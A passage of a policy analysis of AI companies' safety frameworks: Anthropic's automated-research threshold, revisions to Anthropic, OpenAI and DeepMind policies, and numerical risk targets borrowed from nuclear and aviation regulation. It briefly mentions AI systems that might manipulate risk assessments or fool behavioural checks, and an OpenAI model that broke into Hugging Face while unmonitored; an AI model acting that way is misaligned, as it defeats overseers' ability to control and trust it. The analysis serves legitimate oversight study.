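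METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Even people who accept these central figures can disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Read strictly, the policy requires double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would now be 1.2. The actual rate is only about 1.7 times that, so Anthropic would not have met the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, compares the new rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing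 much, and she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her comparison is closer to the other half of the policy's test. But METR used a 19-month average as its baseline, and progress may have been faster than that during the fastest extended period in Anthropic's history.

The acceleration was larger than the best-placed forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies such acceleration closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

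Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The steady index could mean that AI was adding little, or that it was making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the case Anthropic excluded in July. The company's account had changed by late November, when The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the recent gains.

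### The announcement to investors

Anthropic disclosed in its stock offering documents that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had failed to do so in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current models as exceeding the threshold.

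In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses one model, while the offering document describes how fast Anthropic expects its research as a whole to advance.

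The policy's words "observe or expect" allow a determination of this kind. This is sensible because benchmark results, like OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement, measure research that has already taken place, and a company that waited for such proof might train another generation or two of models in the meantime.

However, outsiders can hardly check an expectation. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The policy also sets no time limit, so a company could in principle declare the threshold met whether the doubling it expected was a month or three years away. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could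 show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports.

Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from the document. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk, and an exaggerated warning usually harms them less than an omitted one. Investors may also find a company more attractive if its products are speeding up its own research. These incentives make the announcement weaker evidence than one that went against the company's interests, but they don't suggest that the determination was wrong, and METR's findings make it credible.

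### What Anthropic had to do next

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under the 2025 policy, a model that needed stricter safeguards generally had to have them before the company could deploy it. The present policy instead lists planned measures, separately from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold are as follows:

- It will complete ambitious research projects on security, aimed at unprecedented protection against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched these by April 2026.
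- It will reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical AI development. AI will search these for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles.
- It will assess its models' behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and will test whether these assessments can be fooled.
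- It will become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program together.
- It will report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

The logs address the danger most specific to this threshold. Anthropic told investors that it might lose sight of processes that could become hard for any person or group to understand and control. But the AI that searches the logs would be checking work done largely by AI, and if both models had the same flaw, the search might miss it. Anthropic takes this possibility more seriously in its recommendations for the industry, which call for very high standards of evidence at this level because AI systems may have done much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could have manipulated it.

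Anthropic promises to delay development only in some circumstances. If it has a model over this threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors at this level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It keeps its own most advanced models secret for months, and its rivals may do the same.

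The way Anthropic met the threshold also creates a problem for the rule on outside review. The policy requires this review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But the acceleration test measures a whole company's progress over several generations of models, and in November Anthropic had met the threshold without publicly identifying any model that did so. On a literal reading, the requirement might not yet apply, although METR had already reviewed the August report's section on this subject when the rule did not require it.

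Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination and would publish more. Its policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. If METR's central estimate is right, a six-month gap between reports now covers as much progress as a year did before October 2025.

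## Revising a threshold and telling correction from retreat

Anthropic's threshold for automated research went through five wordings in 21 months. The company has also revised several of its other rules, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised theirs. Some revision was predictable, because the companies wrote their first thresholds for models that didn't exist yet. But a company may also change a threshold because one of its models is about to cross it, and the announcement would probably read much the same in either case.

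### The record of changes

| Date | Change | Company's reason | Effect on required safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 | At the level first chosen, the ability doesn't call for ASL-3 | Reaching it now leads only to more testing and faster preparation |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | None at once |
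| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and the Low and Medium levels | Persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, and the lower levels played no practical role | Persuasive ability can no longer hold up a release |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on rivals | Rivals may release dangerous models without safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Theft by employees adds little to the danger | Security need not stop those insiders |
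| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy | One company can't control the total risk | ASL-3 stays, but stronger safeguards become recommendations |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels | To cover less severe harms | An assessment of remaining risk at lower levels of ability |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new weapons | To track the threat more closely | The same safeguards, for a different set of models |
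| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Models have outgrown the framework | Stricter monitoring at once |

Autonomous replication means a model copying itself onto other computers and keeping itself running there. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had chosen this ability partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. Demoting it to a "checkpoint" probably reduced safety only slightly. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in the same version, and from May 2025 its most capable models had ASL-3 safeguards anyway because of biological risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company no longer checks for autonomy at all because it assumes that its models have it. Less than three years earlier, in 2023, the same ability would have triggered stronger safeguards.

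OpenAI's Low and Medium levels did not block any releases, so dropping them removed no safeguard, but they had let outsiders see a model getting closer to High. Losing the persuasion category is more serious, because under the 2023 framework a High rating in any category would have stopped a release until OpenAI had reduced the risk. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. Eight months later OpenAI had dropped the category, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI (2025) had already written in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments that it was working on new thresholds, so the revision wasn't a sudden reaction to a test.

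Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. It introduced the threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 in April 2026. A model that reaches the TCL for weapons needs an assessment that nobody had to write before, which appears to make the framework stricter. However, because the company hasn't put a number on "severe" harm, outsiders can't tell whether the new level covers only additional cases or also some that would previously have needed a full safety case.

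### What happens if a competitor is less careful

All three companies have left themselves some room to respond to competitors. Anthropic's clause is the oldest, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, traces how it broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

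In February 2026 Anthropic reversed the clause's default. Previously it would start with strong safeguards at each new level and could weaken them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the weaker safeguards now stay in place when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, whereas the strong ones would have stayed before.

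Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's list omits the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. He assumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The list includes a milder promise, which Williams and Freund welcome. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

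OpenAI's clause, dating from April 2025, lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the clause to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public admission is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check it. The last condition is a low bar, since the rival may be the least careful developer.

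Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and a terrorist can use either. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses the other, so each company's marginal risk is zero even though the two models together account for all of the danger. Each company can truthfully defend its release by citing the other's model.

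The argument is much weaker for dangers that each company creates by itself. Suppose that three companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or 2.97%. If one company pauses, the chance falls to 1.99%, so the pause removes about a third of the risk. The pause would do no good only if it made the others more dangerous, for example because the careful company could no longer do leading safety research or influence its rivals. To cancel out the benefit, the chance at each of the remaining two would have to rise from 1% to about 1.5%. That could happen, but it is a strong claim about what rivals would do, and a company that wants to release a model is badly placed to judge it.

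### The promise Anthropic took back

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that language. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It did weaken its promise of stronger ones. For example, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves was a commitment for later levels and is now only a recommendation to the industry.

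Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. It gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic dropped cyberattacks because the models would pass every test.

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts and breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the safety levels existed to make the company keep its commitments even when that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. The new policy relies instead on "strong arguments" for safety, and Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are strong. He finds no rule that could stop a release, and fears that a company without a duty to pause would stop maintaining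 the practical ability to do so.

The timing of some earlier changes supports the general charge. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, just before the promise would have applied and less than eight weeks before it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The change may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-4 for that model.

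Anthropic defends the rewrite partly by admitting that its first plan had not worked. It had hoped that a model would clearly cross a threshold and that this could persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, it encountered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which neither saturated biology tests nor a slow laboratory trial could establish how high the risk was. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

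Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, so it gave up the promise because of what it expected its competitors to do.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a February 2026 post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that moving away from the implied promise to pause is the biggest change, and writes that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky considers it an advantage that the new Risk Reports can't block anything, since the people writing them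 can then be candid.

Events since then give this argument some support. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, and it might have been slower to announce this if doing so had obliged it to stop. But Anthropic had replaced many of its commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Mowshowitz lists several goals due on 1 January 2027, including better internal searches for jailbreaks, and a broad security upgrade due on 1 July 2027. Anthropic had expected to reach most of its goals before automated research arrived, which it thought could happen as soon as early 2027. It met the threshold before those dates, and the older policy would generally have required the safeguards first.

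Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first and then came to support it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and really pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use its escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.
- It could drop the promise openly and offer something else instead.

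They prefer the last of these, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for models above a certain level. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

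The disagreement with Mowshowitz is about whether a promise is worth having if the company will probably break it. Answering no would be too simple.

Counting only the pauses such a promise produces understates its effect. Williams and Freund acknowledge that the promise made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, which could have influenced decisions long before anyone considered a pause. The rewrite didn't change Anthropic's existing safeguards, but it was a retreat in what the company promises to do next.

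### Four questions to ask about a revision

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can usually find out enough to ask four questions:

- *Timing.* Did the company make the change before it knew how its models would perform?
- *Evidence.* Does it cite findings that it didn't have when it wrote the old version?
- *The old wording.* Would a current model, or one about to come out, have triggered it?
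- *Exchange.* Did the company tighten anything in return?

One bad answer doesn't prove that a change is a retreat. Companies often learn that a threshold is badly placed only by testing models against it, so a late change can be the best informed. A late change is also much less suspicious if it makes the threshold easier for a model to reach.

Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 does badly on all four. ASL-3 security had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. On 14 May Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days later, when it must have had most of its test results. So the older standard was about to apply for the first time, and the changelog doesn't show whether the company's security would have met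 it. Anthropic cited no new finding and listed no other change in that version.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from known biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every request than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving everyone an unguarded copy. A jailbreak may still be the more likely route. Anthropic could have made the argument more convincing by publishing it in March, when the company last revised the policy, or by disclosing which insiders it could not yet stop.

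The May 2026 change to the threshold for new weapons is better. The February version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, concerned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The present wording requires only harm comparable to COVID-19, which adds weapons likely to kill about as many people as the pandemic did without excluding any that were harmful enough to count before.

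Anthropic made this change late, after testing Claude Mythos Preview, but it made the severity-of-harm requirement easier for its models to meet. It had not concluded that any of them met the old wording. The other half of the revision is harder to judge. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team, whereas giving such a team a lot of help might have been enough before. Anthropic's only stated reason is that the new wording tracks the threat better, which is a purpose rather than evidence. The change still looks more like a correction than a retreat, because Anthropic gave up part of the old wording that had worked in its favor.

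OpenAI's planned rewrite will be harder to classify as correction or retreat. The company announced it on 18 August 2026 and found two weeks later that Astra was Critical under the existing wording, so the new version will come after a model has triggered the old threshold. OpenAI can cite new evidence from the Hugging Face breach. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that monitoring was not running on the model that broke in because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But that was a failure to apply safeguards during training, and moving the line between High and Critical would not have prevented it.

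OpenAI plans to involve outside organizations and combine its training and deployment safeguards in one framework. Its publications since then point towards stricter rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rewritten Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December.

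When OpenAI revises its framework, readers can start by applying the new definition of Critical to Astra. If Astra would no longer qualify, OpenAI will need to explain what it has learned about the danger since September that justifies the change. If Astra still qualifies, the new framework should contain the standard for Critical safeguards that was missing when OpenAI released the model.

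## Comparing capability thresholds with numerical risk targets

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance of disaster, however it words its thresholds. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants state how large a chance they accept, and several groups of researchers want AI companies to do the same. Whether this would work for AI depends largely on where the numbers would come from.

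### Limits for aircraft, reactors and people

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours equals one failure in 114,155 years of constant flight. Nobody can test directly whether an aircraft meets this limit, so manufacturers work out the rate from the failure rates of individual parts.

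Regulators derived the limit from experience and a guess. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight-hours.

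The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has targets for two stages of a nuclear plant accident. In guidelines that NRC (1997) describes, its staff proposed limits of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years. The tenfold gap means that the containment and other defenses have to stop at least nine out of ten damaged cores from causing a large early release.

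Britain's limits apply to the risk an individual faces. Between the "unacceptable" level of 1 in 10,000 a year and the "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If a measure would save one life over a plant's lifetime, and society values that at £2 million, the operator would probably have to pay £3 million for it but not £100 million. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this rule vague and think it can stifle innovation.

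Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, but they agree much less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. AI companies therefore couldn't look up the right number, even if they could measure the risk perfectly.

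### How a fault tree produces a number

At the NRC's target rate, 100 reactors would average one case of core damage per century, which is too rare for operators to measure the rate by counting accidents. But they can count failures of parts. If each reactor has two emergency generators and operators test each one monthly, that gives 2,400 starts a year. If 24 fail, the failure rate is 1%.

A fault tree combines such rates. The analyst starts with the accident and works backward to the failures that could cause it. An event tree works forward instead, from a first failure to its possible consequences. In this simplified example, with invented figures, a plant loses its outside power supply and needs a generator to keep cooling the core:

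1. The plant loses outside power once every 25 years, or 0.04 times a year.
2. A generator lets the plant down if it fails to start (1%) *or* stops running too soon (2%). The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.
3. One working generator is enough, so the plant is in trouble only if one generator *and* the other fail. If they fail independently, the chance is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%.
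4. Something that disables both at once, such as bad fuel or a flood, adds another 0.2%, for a total of 0.29%.
5. In one case out of ten, the staff can't restore power before the core overheats.

Multiplying 0.04 × 0.0029 × 0.1 gives about 0.000012, or one case of core damage in 86,000 reactor-years. The analyst adds this to the results for all the other ways an accident could start and compares the total with the target.

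Step 4 matters most here because leaving it out would cut the estimated probability by more than two-thirds, to about one in 280,000. But it has the least data, because shared failures are much rarer than failures of a single generator.

### When the estimates met experience

The NRC published the first systematic study of this kind for reactors, WASH-1400, in 1975. The research organization SaferAI describes its history in the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Regulators had previously argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. After experts recognized in 1966 that a melting core could breach those barriers, regulators needed probabilities to argue that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. When work began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

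Critics attacked the risk estimates in WASH-1400, and the NRC rejected some of the study's findings in 1979. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from apparently minor events rather than the spectacular failures that worried regulators. A few months later, a series of minor failures led to the accident at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 was therefore more useful for identifying sources of risk than for estimating how large the risk was.

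The worldwide record is worse than the American target. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-melt events in the industry's history, which totaled more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021. That is about one event per 1,900 reactor-years. If every reactor had just met the target of one per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about two events, with roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of ten or more. But the target is American, and the count includes reactors of many ages and designs worldwide. Visualizing Energy also cautions that the present risk is significantly lower than the historical rate.

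Fukushima shows how an estimate can go badly wrong. If three reactors each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of melting in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance that all three melt in the same year is one in a trillion. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled the emergency power of three reactors, and all three melted. (Visualizing Energy counts them as one event.)

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* estimates risk from the costs of past accidents instead of using fault trees. With 388 reactors in operation, it finds a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, which is equivalent to between one and three such events per 100,000 reactor-years. After Fukushima, NRC staff considered whether a record of real accidents makes calculated probabilities unnecessary. Their report, by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), still describes probabilistic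 risk assessment as an important tool for the agency's decisions.

Nuclear engineers could compare these two kinds of estimate because they had thousands of reactor-years of experience and detailed records of component failures, but AI developers have no comparable experience or records for catastrophes.

### What an AI target would have to specify

In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones".

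Koessler and colleagues give the most careful account of what a numerical risk target would involve. The target has to specify which harms it covers, because a limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit for all AI disasters together. For example, US rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the sum of the three.

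The target also needs to specify a time period and a geographic area. Twelve months would suit a company's planning, but making a biological weapon may take longer, so a one-year target could miss the harm. Since people use the models everywhere, the target should probably cover the whole world. It should also state the added risk in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the same percentage increase means many more deaths if the cause of death is common, like heart attacks, than if it is rare, like shark attacks.

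Then someone has to weigh the harm against the benefits. Maritime regulators took aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using airline revenue to measure the benefit, and applied it to ships. This method would work badly for AI if the main benefit is scientific knowledge that never appears in the developer's revenue.

Raman and colleagues want developers to map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes against their severity, but they doubt that estimates alone are enough to set thresholds. For rare or new kinds of catastrophe, they warn, the estimate may be only "a very broad plausible range". They therefore recommend adding qualitative assessments and involving people from outside the industry in that decision.

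### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has gone furthest in trying to produce the numbers. Its method breaks risk into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Analysts estimate each factor without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible annual damage instead of a single figure. (Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation.)

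*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The researchers linked the estimates to two tests, Cybench, made up of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. According to SaferAI's post, having human experts do the estimating costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks per scenario. Human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts.

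The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems that could solve every problem in both tests would raise it further. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. In the ransom scenario, AI also changed the attackers' most common obstacle from gaining higher privileges on a computer to moving to other machines in the network. A company defending its network could act on this finding even if the dollar figures were wrong.

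The overall figures are much less reliable. For the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human group had problems too. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently ignoring the starting figure.

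In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million, for an average of about $6 million. If a simulated expert raises the usual cost to $1.5 million but leaves out the rare $100 million case, the average falls by three-quarters. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and that seems right.

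*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) uses the same approach to compare companies' thresholds. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In its main calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a figure from California's and New York's AI laws, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

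The $1 billion in the Californian law is the damage from one incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total, 73% of it from phishing, email fraud and common malware. A model that increased all cybercrime by just 0.2% would cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call their inputs illustrative. Still, their figure for safeguards shows that a numerical target could specify how much of the danger protection has to remove, whereas a capability threshold can establish only that a model needs protection.

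### Expected deaths with and without a model

The same four factors can give an estimate for biological attacks. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 20,000 | 25,000 |
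| Successful attacks per year | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 900 |

Each factor at most triples, but together they multiply expected deaths by nine. The model adds an average of 800 deaths a year, although in more than 96% of years no attack would succeed and nobody would die.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the target. Spread over eight billion people, 800 deaths a year is an annual risk of one in ten million per person, a tenth of the level Britain calls broadly acceptable. But the chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from 0.5% to about 3.5%. That increase of about 3 percentage points is roughly 300 times Koessler and colleagues' illustrative limit of 0.01 percentage points.

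The limit on the chance of an attack is the better fit, because the British figure was designed for the risk that one plant poses to an individual, and regulators usually set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. Safeguards would have to prevent about 99.7% of the added attacks to meet the limit on the chance of an attack.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a real estimate of this kind for attacks in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. He asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to produce satisfactory plans. He assumed no new safeguards. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters, then gave their own estimates:

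| | Righetti | Reviewers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, without this AI | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance with it | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, without it | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, with it | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

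The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is encouraging, but they were reviewing his analysis, and people tend to give answers close to a number they have just seen. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought certain AI abilities would multiply the risk of a human-caused epidemic by five, while Righetti's figures imply a factor of almost seven. The institute also helped run his survey, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

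Anterola and colleagues looked at the same problem a year later and declined to give a numerical estimate for biology because they found the evidence too limited, particularly on the later stages of an attack, such as preparing and spreading the agent. They disagree with Righetti mainly about whether an estimate with a range this wide is worth publishing.

### How far wrong the answer could be

In the invented example, if the true value of each factor could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate, its highest value is ten times its lowest. Expected deaths with the model are then 9 a year if all four factors are at their lowest and 90,000 a year if all four are at their highest, which is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, times as many.

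Four unrelated errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If each tenfold range is a 90% interval, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the product covers a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, which puts the expected deaths between 90 and 9,000. But an analyst who overestimates the number of terrorists may also overestimate their skill, and shared errors like this widen the interval back towards a factor of 10,000. Righetti's interval for his scenario with AI covers a factor of about 250.

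Even so, a wide range of estimates can sometimes settle a decision. The limit of 0.01 percentage points applies to the chance of an attack, so the number of deaths is not needed and three uncertain factors remain. If all three are at their lowest, both with and without the model, the chance of an attack rises by about 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the limit. All the analysts would therefore reject the unprotected model, although their estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000.

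Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough is much harder. If they prevent 99.7% of the added attacks, the best estimate is at the limit, and the true value could easily be above or below it.

### The dispute over false precision

People who oppose numerical targets worry that readers will remember "900 deaths" and forget the range. Replacing the number with a word such as "low" makes the uncertainty harder to see without removing it. A company can avoid most of the problem by rounding the number and publishing the range, unless a rule depends on whether a single figure is above or below the limit.

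Attackers and defenders also adapt, unlike equipment such as generators. If a company blocks one of two equally promising routes to a weapon, an attacker who can switch to the other loses nothing, but a simple risk model that splits the attempts between the routes would show the risk falling by half. One commenter on SaferAI's post argued that cyberattacks could rise sharply once they became very profitable, while heavy losses would make defenders spend more. He thought it would be better to describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly about the total damage, since they would take such reactions into account.

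SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The commenter answered that if experts agree on the details but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the details fit together, and that this disagreement doesn't show up in the organizers' formula. SaferAI conceded that it didn't know whether the advantage of narrow questions remains after the answers are multiplied together, and said it would like to try both methods and compare them. The comparison is sensible because a large gap between the results would show that something is missing from the formula or from the experts' reasoning.

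The lack of failure data is the most serious objection. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a test score to a change in any of their factors, so the connection depends entirely on judgment. SaferAI hasn't yet checked its models against real incidents.

Supporters of numerical targets reply that only numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly move, analysts know they have to revise it, whereas nobody can refute a prediction of a "significant" increase. This argument works well for cybercrime, where attacks happen every day, although the data would reveal only a large error. An extra $67.9 billion, for example, would be a 14% increase in a total that researchers know only to within a factor of ten. The argument hardly works for epidemics. It would take about 300 years without an attack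 to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, the 1% yearly risk in Righetti's scenario.

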